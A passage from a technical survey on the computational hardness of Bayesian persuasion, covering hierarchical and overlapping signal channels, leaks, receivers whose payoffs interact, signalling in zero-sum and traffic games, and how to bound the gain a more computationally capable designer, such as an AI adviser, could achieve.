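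Zabarnyi relies on a theorem by Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica about such nesting. In a forest, the designer can choose a distribution of beliefs for each receiver separately, as long as each distribution averages to the prior and each superior's distribution is a mean-preserving spread of her direct subordinate's. A mean-preserving spread is more dispersed around the same average. The designer does not have to check larger groups for consistency.

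An additive objective depends only on these distributions. Zabarnyi shows that an optimal scheme needs only beliefs of 0, 1 and the receivers' thresholds, so with 100 receivers a linear program with about 10,000 unknowns finds the optimum. Sharing can still lower the value. If the supplier earned 1 per purchase, it would earn 2.5 on average under the best private scheme, because manager 1 always buys if she knows nothing. Both hierarchies reduce this to 2.25, because the supplier can't inform the others while keeping manager 1 ignorant.

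An anonymous objective also depends on how many receivers act. The algorithm records each receiver's belief and the number of her subordinates who act, adding up the counts from the bottom of the hierarchy. With 100 receivers, there are again only about 10,000 combinations of belief and count for each receiver. The designer doesn't have to list all the resulting signals, because it can draw them as needed from the top of the hierarchy down.

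### Where hierarchies become hard

Private signals allow exact solutions for supermodular objectives because the designer can coordinate its recommendations so that whenever a sceptical receiver acts, those who are easier to persuade act too. In a chain, however, a superior may have learned that the state is bad while her subordinate still acts. Zabarnyi proves that optimizing supermodular objectives is NP-hard even when every group is a chain of three people, and that no FPTAS exists unless P = NP.

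The proof starts from max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Each point becomes a chain of three receivers, who act at beliefs of at least 4/5, 1/4 and 3/4 from top to bottom. Two heavily weighted parts of the objective force every optimal scheme into a pattern where, with probability 1/16, the state is bad and exactly one of the top and bottom receivers in every chain acts. A third part, with less weight, rewards the designer for each link with an acting top receiver at one end and an acting bottom receiver at the other. To maximize this part, the designer has to divide the chains into those where the top receiver acts and those where the bottom receiver acts, with as many links as possible between the two groups, which solves max-cut.

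Approximate solutions remain easy to compute when the hierarchy has few levels. With L levels, Zabarnyi's algorithms guarantee 1/L of the optimum for supermodular objectives and (1 − 1/e)/L for submodular ones. With three levels, that is about 33 and 21 percent. For submodular objectives, the designer picks a level at random, announces it, and sends the usual private signals to that level only. This works because people on the same level of a forest never see each other's signals.

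If people can have more than one direct superior, even anonymous objectives become hard to optimize. Suppose junior managers buy only if they are certain that the product is good, while supervisors buy if they know nothing. The supplier gains from persuading b juniors when the product is good and from keeping all but k of the supervisors as buyers when it is bad. Telling a junior the truth also tells all of her supervisors, so the supplier must find b juniors who have at most k supervisors between them, which is NP-hard.

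This rules out an FPTAS even when there are only two states, the objective has three possible values, and no chain is longer than two people. But the supplier may lose very little by failing to find the right juniors. With 100 supervisors and k = 10, the proof guarantees a loss of only about one in two million, so it leaves open whether a fast algorithm could always come within 1 percent of the optimum.

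### Overlapping channels

A local politician may advertise in several newspapers whose readers partly overlap. One receiver dominates another if they see at least the same channels. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) prove that one arrangement of channels is at least as good for the designer as another, for every prior and every set of payoffs, exactly when every dominating pair in the first is also a dominating pair in the second. They credit Galperti and Perego with an earlier, analogous result. In *Games with information constraints*, Galperti and Perego study agents who pass on information before playing a game, and identify which of these spillovers restrict the outcome more.

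Overlapping channels are as good as private ones if no receiver sees all of another's channels. Suppose Ann reads newspapers 1 and 2, Bob reads 2 and 3, and Cat reads 1 and 3. To send Ann a secret yes or no, the designer tosses a coin and prints the result in newspaper 1. In newspaper 2 it prints "same" if heads means yes, or "different" if tails means yes. Ann reads both and can work out the answer. Bob sees only "same" or "different" and Cat sees only the coin result, so neither learns anything about the answer. Cryptographers call this secret sharing. It lets a designer reach 1,000 receivers privately with 13 channels, but it fails if Bob and Cat share what they read.

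A designer can benefit when receivers share more of their signals. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, consider nine clients who initially think a product has a 1/3 probability of being good, and who adopt it if that probability rises to at least 1/2. The company needs five of them to adopt, and linked clients see each other's signals.

| Links between clients | Number of links | Company's best value |
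|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14/15 |
| Four pairs and one client alone | 4 | 8/9 |
| A circle | 9 | 14/15 |
| Everyone with everyone | 36 | 2/3 |

Without links, the company can persuade each client to adopt a bad product half the time. That gives 4.5 adopters on average, so it can form a group of five 90 percent of the time. Paired clients always act alike, so a group of exactly five must include the one unpaired client, who can be persuaded only half the time. Otherwise the company has to persuade three pairs, which is one more client than it needs, and a bad product succeeds only 5/6 of the time. In the circle, each client sees two neighbours' signals, but each neighbour also sees a signal that she doesn't. The circle therefore contains no dominating pair, and the company can again succeed 90 percent of the time. Kerman and colleagues note that new links can't raise the value if every existing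 dominating pair remains.

Signals that some receivers share can also be computationally harder to design than fully private or fully public ones. When there are two states and the designer earns a prize for each of several groups in which enough receivers act, fast algorithms find the best private scheme and the best public one. But Babichenko and colleagues prove that finding the best scheme for channels in general is NP-hard in this setting, using the same puzzle as the proof about juniors with several supervisors.

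### One signal per district

Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, study a candidate who must win a majority of districts. The designer can send each district its own signal, which all voters there see. Suppose nine voters live in three districts of three, with the same prior of 1/3 and threshold of 1/2 as the nine clients. In the bad state, each voter then votes for the candidate at most half the time.

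- With a public signal, everyone votes alike, and the candidate wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.
- With one signal per district, the designer can win a different pair of districts each time. Each district is available half the time in the bad state, which makes 1.5 districts on average and is enough for a pair 3/4 of the time. The candidate wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 = 5/6.
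- With private signals, the designer needs only two voters in each of two districts. Rotating both the districts and the voters uses each voter 4/9 of the time, so the candidate always wins.

The best private scheme is easy to compute for any number of states, by applying the formula for k receivers out of n first to the voters in each district and then to the districts. When the voters in each district share one signal, no fast algorithm guarantees any fraction of the optimum unless P = NP, because an election with a single district is an ordinary election with a public signal, which is already this hard.

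Castiglioni and Gatti make the problem tractable again by allowing nearly obedient voters and slightly lowering the number of votes needed to win each district. Their algorithm searches over a coarse set of beliefs for each district separately, then coordinates the districts as if each were a private receiver. When the whole country gets one public signal, they also have to lower the number of districts needed to win.

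### Leaks

An unexpected leak can do more damage than sharing that the designer knows about and can plan for. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example with a seller and three buyers. When the product is bad, the seller can persuade the first buyer every time, the second buyer half the time, and the third, a sceptic, only once in 1,000 times. The best private scheme tells everyone to buy when the product is good, and earns about 0.9 on average when it is bad. But if the sceptic posts the "don't buy" signal she usually gets when the product is bad, the others know it is bad, because she never gets that signal when it is good. The seller's average profit from a bad product then falls to about 0.002.

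A seller who expects one leak can add noise. In the good state, it sends each buyer "buy" or "don't buy" by an independent coin toss. In the bad state, it sends each combination of recommendations that includes a "buy" only a quarter as often as before. A leaked "don't buy" then doesn't prove which state holds, and it is still in buyers' interest to follow a recommendation to buy. The seller earns about 0.22 in the bad state but sells less in the good state.

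Suppose each receiver may see up to k leaked signals, and the scheme must remain obedient whichever signals leak. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this requirement divides the designer's value by about 2ᵏ for supermodular objectives, up to a limit of about n, the number of receivers, and by about k for submodular ones. With 1,000 receivers and a supermodular objective, roughly ten leaks per receiver can therefore make private signals worth no more than a public one.

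The seller's loss also depends on which buyer leaks her signal. The first buyer always receives "buy", so her signal reveals nothing. If one randomly chosen buyer will broadcast her signal, the seller can always send the sceptic "don't buy" and keep about two-thirds of its original value.

### Choosing the channel rules

Someone who sets the rules for an adviser's channels can lower the value the adviser can achieve by letting decision-makers see one another's signals. Making all signals public lowers it most. Partial sharing lowers the value only if it creates dominating pairs, so requiring each client to forward her advice to two colleagues may have no effect. Copying the signals to a compliance officer who makes no decisions doesn't lower the value unless she passes on what she reads. The pooled signals may still help her detect a hidden objective.

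Sharing can also make the best scheme harder to find, but with two states this gives a designer with more computing power only a limited advantage. A designer with modest computing power can still compute the best public scheme and send the same signal through every channel. Extra computing power then adds at most the difference between the value of that scheme and the best value the channels allow. For the supplier whose manager 1 sees everything, these values are 3/4 and 5/6. With many states, the best public scheme is itself hard to find, so a designer with modest computing power may not have this fallback.

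## Signals to receivers whose payoffs depend on one another

The model has so far ruled out externalities, where one receiver's action changes another's payoff. For example, a journey takes longer when other drivers choose the same road, and a shop earns less when a rival opens next door. With externalities, the receivers play a game with one another after the designer sends its signals. Each has to predict what the others will do, and the designer can influence these predictions as well as beliefs about the state.

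### Informing and coordinating

Suppose two bakers are each deciding whether to open a shop in a village. Demand is high with probability 0.4 and low with probability 0.6. A baker who stays away gets 0, and one who opens gets the following.

| | The other stays away | The other opens |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | 1 | −1 |
| Low demand | −1 | −3 |

A landlord who has surveyed demand wants exactly one shop to open. When demand is high, he tosses a coin and privately tells one baker to open and the other to stay away. When demand is low, he does the same two-thirds of the time and otherwise tells both to stay away. A baker who hears "open" knows that the other will stay away. Her expected gain, up to division by the probability of the recommendation, is

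0.4 × 1/2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/2 × (−1) = 0,

so she obeys. A baker who hears "stay away" would lose by opening in every case. Exactly one shop opens with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. The landlord can't do better, because a lone shop gains 1 when demand is high and loses 1 when it is low. The losses can't outweigh the gains, so the probability of a lone shop with low demand is at most 0.4.

The landlord needs both his knowledge and his ability to coordinate the bakers. If he hadn't seen the survey, he couldn't persuade anyone to open, because even a lone shop loses 0.2 on average. If he published the survey but gave no advice, each baker would have to guess what the other would do. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each opens with probability 1/2 when demand is high, and exactly one shop opens only 20 percent of the time overall.

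Game theorists call an obedient private scheme of this kind a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Celli, Coniglio and Gatti (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games*, give the definition, which they credit to Bergemann and Morris. Let a be a list of recommended actions, one for each receiver, and let φ(θ, a) be the probability that the designer sends this list in state θ. Let uᵢ(θ, a) now be receiver i's whole payoff when everyone follows the list. The scheme is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if

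Σ_θ Σ_{a: aᵢ = r} λ(θ) φ(θ, a) [uᵢ(θ, a) − uᵢ(θ, a with r′ in place of r)] ≥ 0

for each receiver i, each recommended action r and each alternative r′. The second sum covers all lists that recommend r to receiver i, because she sees only her own recommendation and has to average over what the others may have heard.

These inequalities describe everything that private signals can achieve. For any private signals and any equilibrium the receivers then play, the designer can merge the signals that lead a receiver to the same action, just as without externalities, and the merged scheme satisfies the inequalities. Conversely, if a scheme satisfies them, obeying its recommendations is an equilibrium. With only one possible state, the definition reduces to an ordinary correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator coordinates the players but has nothing to reveal.

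Finding the best Bayes correlated equilibrium is again a linear program, with kⁿ unknowns per state for n receivers with k actions each. Its dual again leads to a search for the best combination of actions. With penalty rates αᵢ(r, r′) for disobedience, the designer has to find the list a that maximises

f(θ, a) + Σᵢ Σ_{r′} αᵢ(aᵢ, r′) [uᵢ(θ, a) − uᵢ(θ, a with r′ in place of aᵢ)].

With externalities, each receiver's contribution to this sum depends on what the other receivers do, instead of being a fixed weight. The search can therefore be hard even when the designer's objective is additive.

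### Which equilibrium the receivers play

*Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities* (Shaki, Gan and Kraus, 2025) describes a company that wants a committee to approve its drug, which is safe with probability 0.25. The committee has two senior members with two votes each and three junior members with one vote each, and approval takes four of the seven votes. Members get 0 if the drug is rejected. If it is approved, their payoffs depend on how they voted.

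| | Voted yes, safe | Voted yes, unsafe | Voted no, safe | Voted no, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 1 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Junior | 1 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

Suppose the company publishes its trial results, and everyone expects a unanimous yes. No single member can change the outcome, so each thinks only about how her own vote will look. A senior member then votes yes if she thinks the drug is safe with probability at least 1/3, and a junior member if the probability is at least 5/8. The company can design a trial that raises the members' belief that the drug is safe to 5/8 with probability 0.25/(5/8) = 0.4, so it can win approval 40 percent of the time.

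But a unanimous no is also an equilibrium, even if everyone knows that the drug is safe, because no member can get it approved alone. The company's 40 percent therefore depends on the committee playing the equilibrium that the company prefers. Bayes correlated equilibrium involves the same assumption, because it requires only that obeying is best for each receiver if the others obey. A designer can thus achieve less than its theoretical value when receivers doubt that others will follow the advice.

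### Zero-sum games with a public signal

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. *On the Hardness of Signaling* (Dughmi, 2014) studies these games for that reason. If the designer's problem is still hard, the cause can't be the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. The state determines the table of payoffs. The designer sends both players the same signal, and they update their belief about the state and play the game with payoffs averaged according to that belief. The designer tries to maximize the first player's payoff.

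Dughmi's main example is a game between an attacker and a defender of a computer network. The state is which one machine is vulnerable, and all machines are equally likely. The attacker picks a machine and gains 1 if it has a link to the vulnerable one. In the simplest version, the defender protects one machine. The attacker's payoff falls by a fixed penalty if the defender protects the vulnerable machine, and by the same penalty again if the defender protects the machine the attacker picked. Suppose the penalty is 2 and the network has two offices of ten machines each, with every two machines in the same office linked and no links between offices.

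| What the designer announces | Chance that the attack hits a link | Expected penalty | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vulnerable machine | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Its office | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

An exact announcement helps the attacker find a link, but it also helps the defender see what to protect. So the designer wants to divide the machines into groups that are large but densely linked. This is easy when the groups are two known offices, but Dughmi makes it hard by hiding the groups in a random network.

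The hidden groups come from the planted clique problem, which Cheng and colleagues also used for their random instances. A clique is a set of vertices all linked to one another. The task is to recover a planted clique of k vertices from a graph of n vertices in which a coin toss decided each link outside the clique. Dughmi assumes that, for some k that grows faster than (log n)² but slower than √n, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with a probability that stays above a fixed positive level.

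A signalling scheme must group nearly all the states, so planting one clique isn't enough. Dughmi plants about 3n/k cliques, which together cover roughly 95 percent of the vertices. Recovering a fixed share of them is no easier than recovering the clique in a graph with only one planted. Given such a graph, the rest can be added. An algorithm can't distinguish the original clique from the added ones, so if it recovers a tenth of them all, it finds the original about a tenth of the time.

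A designer who knows the cliques can announce which one contains the vulnerable machine. The attacker then attacks a random member of that clique and gets at least 0.8 on average. Outside the cliques, only about half the pairs between any two reasonably large groups of machines are linked, so attacks hit a link about half the time. Dughmi proves that any scheme worth noticeably more than 0.5 contains enough information to recover a share of the cliques. A fast algorithm for good signalling would therefore refute the planted clique conjecture.

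This argument works only if the total penalty is large, because otherwise the designer could use small groups. If the defender protects only one machine, the penalty has to grow with the network, so rescaling payoffs to lie between −1 and 1 shrinks the gap between 0.8 and 0.5 towards zero. Dughmi could therefore rule out a fixed additive error only for games where the defender protects many machines at once and so has a very large number of strategies. For an ordinary table of payoffs, the result ruled out an FPTAS but not a PTAS.

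*Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) closed this gap with a different game. The defender can choose one ordinary column of the payoff table, where the attacker gets 1 for hitting a link, or one of many random columns. Most entries in a random column give the attacker 2, but about 3 in 80 give −18. If the attack and the belief are both spread over many machines, every random column averages more than 1 for the attacker, so the defender prefers the ordinary column. If either concentrates on too few machines, some random column has −18 for all of them. Some scheme in this game is worth at least 0.99, and any scheme worth at least 0.97 reveals enough of the cliques to refute the conjecture. So if the conjecture is true, there is no PTAS.

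This result has limited practical meaning. The proved gap is 0.02 in a game whose payoffs run from −20 to 20, and the defender has more than n^300,000 strategies, a number that is polynomial in n but impractically large. Bhaskar and colleagues also prove that no FPTAS exists unless P = NP, but for a network of 100 machines this proof concerns only errors smaller than about 10⁻¹⁶. They find a PTAS for Dughmi's original game with a fixed penalty.

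*Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2015) independently ruled out a PTAS under the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, finding a scheme within some fixed error of the optimum takes at least n^(log n) steps, up to lower-order factors in the exponent. The proof again divides a puzzle with n variables into groups of about √n. The state includes random values for one group. Both players want to choose values that fit these, and the first player gets a small bonus if the players' values also fit each other. The designer earns the full bonus only by steering both players towards one complete solution, so finding a good scheme would solve the puzzle.

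The lower bound is nearly exact, because the sampling method of Cheng and colleagues also solves these games approximately in quasi-polynomial time. NP-hardness is therefore unlikely for a fixed additive error. Rubinstein proves that approximation within some constant ratio is NP-hard, but the proof uses games where the first player's payoffs can be negative, which makes ratios hard to interpret.

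Rubinstein argues that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is more believable than the planted clique conjecture because the hypothesis concerns only the worst case. The planted clique conjecture assumes more, but it implies that nearly all games drawn from a certain random family are hard. A more capable designer would then have an advantage in typical games from this family, although real conflicts may be very different from these games.

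The problem becomes harder if the designer cares about the players' actions and not just their payoffs. Bhaskar and colleagues construct games in which the designer wants the second player to pick a particular action. It is NP-hard to tell whether the best scheme achieves this at least half the time or never. The proof relies on the players choosing exactly optimal strategies. If they tolerate small losses, the quasi-polynomial method works again.

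Rubinstein also considers a designer who lies about its scheme, such as a mechanic who promises to report every fault but always says the car is in excellent condition. The designer has to choose both the promised scheme, which the receivers believe, and the real one. With payoffs between 0 and 1, even coming within 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the optimum is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can guarantee a liar more than a negligible payoff. Computing power may therefore be worth more to a dishonest designer than to an honest one. But the model assumes that the receivers never notice the lie, and Rubinstein expects them to stop believing the signals if the game is repeated often enough.

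### Road traffic

The designer may want the same thing as the receivers, as when a navigation service tries to shorten everyone's journey. Even then, withholding facts can help. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Dughmi, the reward for cooperation depends on a number equally likely to take any value between −3 and 3, and both players cooperate if they expect it to be at least 1. They never cooperate if they are told nothing, and they cooperate a third of the time if they are told the number. If the designer tells them only whether it is above −1, they cooperate two-thirds of the time, because the values above −1 average exactly 1, and both players are better off.

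The same effect occurs in a road network that illustrates Braess's paradox. Drivers go from S to T through A or B. The roads from S to A and from B to T each take x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use them. The roads from S to B and from A to T always take one hour. A bridge leads from A to B.

Without the bridge, half the drivers take each route, and everyone needs 1/2 + 1 = 1.5 hours. With a free-flowing bridge, everyone drives from S to A to B to T and needs two hours. No driver can save time by switching, because the other routes also take two hours.

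Suppose an accident blocks the bridge on 5 percent of days and adds ten hours to the crossing. If the navigation service reports the state of the bridge each morning, the average journey takes 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 1.975 hours. If it reports nothing, drivers expect the bridge to take half an hour, just long enough for them to avoid it, and the average falls to 1.5 hours. A dispatcher who could assign drivers to routes couldn't do better.

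In a large network, the service would have to work out which roads drivers should avoid. Bhaskar and colleagues use this to prove that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm guarantees a total travel time below 4/3 of the optimum, even if all drivers make the same trip and delays rise linearly with traffic. They start from a theorem by Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden that choosing the best roads to close is equally hard.

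The signalling problem has two copies of the network, and in each state one road has a huge delay. One public signal makes drivers suspect the entrance to the second copy and the harmful roads in the first, so they all use the first copy and avoid its harmful roads. The other signal reverses the roles of the two copies. Each signal also makes drivers suspect the useful roads of the unused copy, so that the beliefs average out to the prior. A good scheme therefore identifies the roads to close.

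A service with little computing power can reach the 4/3 guarantee by fully disclosing the state of the roads. If drivers followed orders, full disclosure would give the lowest possible travel time. When delays are linear, selfish driving adds at most a third to that time, so average travel time under full disclosure is at most 4/3 of what any public scheme achieves. Unlimited computing power can therefore reduce total travel time by at most a quarter compared with full disclosure.

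In many networks, even this saving is impossible. *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* (Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues, 2022) studies delays that are linear in traffic plus a fixed amount that depends on the state. It proves that full disclosure is optimal if all drivers make the same trip and the network is series-parallel, meaning it is built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. For any other network, some delays of this form make full disclosure suboptimal. The Braess network is not series-parallel because of the bridge between A and B.

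The theorem fails when drivers have different options. Griesbach and colleagues give an example with two parallel roads and two equally likely states. Road 1 takes x hours in the first state and x + 1 in the second. Road 2 takes one hour in the first state and half an hour in the second. Half the drivers must use road 1, and the other half can choose either road.

| | Average time with full disclosure | Average time with no signal |
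|---|---|---|
| Drivers who must use road 1 | 1.25 hours | 1 hour |
| Drivers who can choose | 0.75 hours | 0.75 hours |
| All drivers | 1 hour | 0.875 hours |

With full disclosure, drivers who have a choice crowd onto road 1 in the first state, although this saves them no time. With no signal, they always take road 2. When delays are nonlinear, full disclosure can lengthen trips even if all drivers are alike. If one of two roads takes x² hours and the other x² + 1, and drivers don't know which is which, they split evenly and their trips average 3/4 of an hour. If they know, they all take the better road and need an hour.

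For a general network, the designer must find which sets of roads drivers may use under different beliefs. Given a list of these sets, a linear program finds the best scheme. With two states, Griesbach and colleagues can produce the list in time polynomial in its length. The list can be exponentially long, but it had a low two-digit number of entries in their experiments on a simplified road network of Sioux Falls. So for at least one realistic map, a weak designer may be able to compute the optimum.

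*Signaling in Bayesian Network Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2020) studies an app that privately recommends routes to a finite number of travellers. They decide in advance whether to use the app, just as receivers in Xu's model adopt an adviser as a whole. In the paper's example, three researchers travel from an airport to a conference. Normally the app sends all three along the fast road. During roadworks it picks one at random to take that road and sends the other two along the alternative.

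If all travellers make the same trip and delays are linear, a fast algorithm finds the best scheme. Only the number of travellers on each road matters, because the app can assign travellers to roads at random. Finding the best list of recommendations is then a standard minimum-cost flow problem. If travellers have different options, the app also has to decide who takes which road, and the problem is NP-hard. It remains NP-hard even when there is no hidden state and each traveller picks one road from her own list, in which case the difficulty comes entirely from coordinating the travellers.

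### Many receivers of a few types

Symmetry also helps in games other than traffic. Shaki and colleagues assume that the receivers belong to a few types, such as senior and junior members, and that payoffs depend only on how many receivers of each type take each action. A hundred receivers with three actions each have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible combinations of choices. If the receivers are split evenly between two types, there are only about 1.8 million possible sets of counts.

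Their model also lets up to d receivers disobey together. When the committee thinks the drug is safe with probability 5/8, each senior member expects 5/8 − 3 × 3/8 = −1/2 from approval. Neither can stop it alone, but if both switch to no, the committee rejects the drug and they get 0. If pairs can act together, the company must therefore raise the committee's belief that the drug is safe to at least 3/4, and its chance of approval under a public signal falls from 40 percent to 1/3. Allowing this also removes the equilibrium in which everyone votes against a drug known to be safe, because the two senior members can approve it themselves.

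When receivers can disobey as a group, recommending actions is not enough. Shaki and colleagues give an example with two receivers and two equally likely states. The designer wants both to choose action 1, which pays each of them 1. They could instead agree that one takes action 2 and the other action 3. In the first state, this pays 0 for action 2 and 10 for action 3, and in the second state the payoffs are reversed. All other combinations pay −1. If the designer only recommends action 1, both expect 5 from the alternative and switch together. If it also reveals the state, one receiver knows she would get 0 and refuses to switch. The designer's message must therefore include enough information to make at least one member of every possible group refuse.

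Shaki and colleagues add this information in a compact form and obtain polynomial-time algorithms for three kinds of channel:

- public channels, where everyone sees the recommendations and the extra information;
- private channels, where each receiver sees only her own;
- semi-private channels, where the recommendations are public but the extra information is private.

For private channels, the designer also has to choose at random which receivers of the same type get which message. All three results require the numbers of types, actions and joint deviators to be fixed, and the linear programs grow steeply with each. If d can grow with the problem, finding the best scheme is NP-hard for all three channels.

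### Receivers who act in turn

In an auction or a negotiation, receivers may act several times and see some of each other's moves. A complete plan must therefore specify an action for every situation a receiver may face. With 20 situations and two options in each, she has about a million plans. Celli and colleagues study private recommendations of such plans when the qualities of different actions are independent. Even with one receiver, computing the best scheme is intractable if she can decide whether to follow each recommendation after seeing it. They therefore assume that receivers decide whether to follow the scheme before getting any signals.

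An example with one receiver shows why this helps the designer. An established company wants a potential rival to stay out of a market. The market is easy to enter with probability 0.3 and hard otherwise. The rival can enter, stay out or propose a partnership, and proposing one costs the rival nothing if the market is hard. If the rival commits to following the company's recommendation before hearing it, the company can always recommend "stay out" when the market is hard and toss a coin between "enter" and "stay out" when it is easy. This is worth 0.7 to the company. If the rival could reconsider after hearing "stay out", it would propose a partnership instead, and the most the company could achieve would fall to 0.55.

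Celli and colleagues find the best scheme in polynomial time when there are two receivers who commit in advance. They show that a receiver can reproduce any pattern of behaviour by randomising over a small number of complete plans, so the designer doesn't have to consider every possible plan. With three or more receivers, the problem remains NP-hard even if they commit in advance.

### Separating the two sources of difficulty

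Assuming that everyone already knows the state shows whether a problem is hard because of the information or because of the game. Zero-sum games become easy under this assumption, because linear programming finds the equilibrium and the designer has nothing left to decide. Public traffic signals also become easy, because a standard optimisation method finds the equilibrium. The hardness in both cases is informational, since it comes from choosing what the players should believe. The problem of making private recommendations to travellers who have different options stays NP-hard, so its hardness comes from the game.

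It is an instance of a more general problem. As Shaki and colleagues note, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had already shown that the best correlated equilibrium is hard to find in many games with a compact description. In these games, payoffs follow from a short rule, such as the delay on each road, instead of a table with an entry for every combination of actions. With a full table, the linear program for the best equilibrium is not much larger than the table, and ordinary software can solve it, but the table grows exponentially with the number of receivers. Finding some correlated equilibrium is still easy in many compact games, so a mediator with little computing power can usually coordinate the receivers, though perhaps not in the way that is best for the mediator.

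When receivers' payoffs depend on one another, a designer that knows no more than they do can still steer them by coordinating their choices. It would have no influence without these externalities. More computing power may help it find better ways to coordinate the receivers. An auditor who looks only for withheld facts would miss this influence.

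## How to estimate what a more capable designer gains

To measure what better search is worth, compare two designers in the same case. The gain is

value of the stronger designer's scheme − value of the weaker designer's scheme,

where value means the designer's expected payoff. The two designers have the same knowledge, commitment power and channel, and their schemes must meet the same standard of obedience. When the judge tolerated a loss of 0.1, the prosecutor's conviction rate rose from 0.6 to 2/3 without any extra computing. Comparing one designer's exactly obedient scheme with another's nearly obedient one would therefore exaggerate the gain.

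No designer can exceed the optimum, so a more capable designer gains at most the optimum minus the weaker designer's value. If the weaker designer's algorithm guarantees a fraction r of the optimum, even unlimited computing power adds at most a fraction 1 − r of the optimum.

### The largest possible gain, case by case

The limits below follow from theorems by Dughmi and Xu, Babichenko and Barman, Xu, Castiglioni and colleagues, and Zabarnyi. All rows assume no externalities and a monotone objective.

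| Case | What a fast algorithm guarantees | Largest possible gain, as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Private signals, known payoffs; additive, supermodular or anonymous objective | The optimum | None |
| Private signals, known payoffs; submodular objective | 1 − 1/e of the optimum | 1/e, or about 37% |
| Private signals, unknown types; supermodular or anonymous objective | No constant fraction | No constant bound below 100% |
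| Public signal, fixed number of states; any objective | The optimum | None |
| Public signal, many states; additive objective | 1/n of the optimum | No constant bound below 100% |
| Public signal, many states; k-vote rule | Nothing | 100% |
| Hierarchy with three levels, two states; supermodular objective | 1/3 of the optimum | 67% |
| Hierarchy with three levels, two states; submodular objective | 21% of the optimum | 79% |

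Each row gives an upper limit on the gain, which may be zero in a particular case. A large share of the optimum can also be small in absolute terms, like the 11 percentage points in the colouring construction with nine colours.

The table omits nearly obedient receivers because the guarantee for them uses the best exactly obedient scheme as its benchmark. For public signals and monotone submodular objectives, Xu's algorithm comes within a fraction ε of that benchmark, but a stronger designer could exploit the receivers' tolerance too and might do much better.

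### A scheme that ignores the objective

When there are two states and the objective is submodular, a designer with private signals can secure 1 − 1/e of the optimum with almost no computing. Dughmi and Xu's scheme considers each receiver separately:

- If she would gain by acting in both states, always tell her to act.
- If she would lose by acting in both states, never tell her to act.
- If she would gain g in one state, which has probability p, and lose l in the other, always tell her to act in the first state. In the second, tell her to act with probability pg / ((1 − p)l), or 1 if that is smaller.

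The designer draws each recommendation independently of the others. The scheme takes one short calculation per receiver, and the objective appears nowhere in it.

In the example with nine receivers, the scheme produces the independent recommendations described earlier. If the designer needs at least one receiver to act, the value of these recommendations is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.69, compared with an optimum of 1. With 100 receivers in the same family of examples, the scheme's value falls to about 0.64, and it approaches 1 − 1/e as the group grows.

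The first of the proof's two parts is a theorem by Agrawal, Ding, Saberi and Ye about how much payoff is lost by ignoring correlation. For a given state, let xᵢ be the probability that receiver i acts, and let M be the highest average payoff that any correlated recommendations with these probabilities can achieve. Suppose a set of receivers grows over one unit of time, with each receiver i added at random moments at rate xᵢ, independently of the others.

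1. Suppose the set so far is S. Adding a whole group drawn from the best correlated scheme would raise the average payoff to at least M, an increase of at least M − f(S).
2. Because of diminishing returns, the members of that group are worth at least as much in total when the designer adds each of them to S separately. The payoff therefore grows at a rate of at least M − f(S).
3. As with continuous greedy, at most 1/e of the gap to M is therefore left at the end.
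4. By then, receiver i is in the set with probability 1 − e^(−xᵢ), which is no more than xᵢ. Independent recommendations with the full probabilities xᵢ do at least as well.

The second part uses the fact that there are only two states. If a receiver's interests differ between the states, acting hurts her in only one of them. Raising her probability of acting in that state as far as the obedience constraint allows can't lower a monotone objective, so the same probabilities are best for every monotone objective.

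The scheme's performance depends on the objective, even though its recommendations don't. For the nine receivers, the values are as follows.

| The designer's payoff | Objective-blind scheme | Best private scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Number of receivers who act | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 if at least one acts | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 if at least two act | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 1 if all nine act | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The guarantee covers only the first two rows, because the other two objectives are not submodular. When all nine receivers must act, the scheme succeeds almost only in the good state, because recommendations are independent and all nine receivers almost never get one to act in the bad state.

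All four objectives are anonymous, so a laptop can compute the best scheme for each, and none of these differences comes from greater computing power. The gap of 0.31 between 0.69 and 1 arises because the blind scheme ignores the objective. Someone who used the blind scheme as the baseline for an AI adviser would credit the adviser with a gain of 0.31 that a designer with modest computing power could also have achieved.

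### Why the scheme fails with many states

When there are many states, acting may hurt a receiver in several of them, and the designer has to decide in which of those states to use the receiver's limited willingness to act. Dughmi and Xu show how badly a designer can do by making that decision without considering the objective.

This example has nine receivers and 82 equally likely states. Every receiver gains 1 by acting in one state and loses 1 by acting in any of the other 81, the harmful states. Under the obedience constraint, each receiver can therefore act in the equivalent of at most one harmful state. The designer earns 1 in nine of the harmful states if at least one receiver acts, and nothing otherwise.

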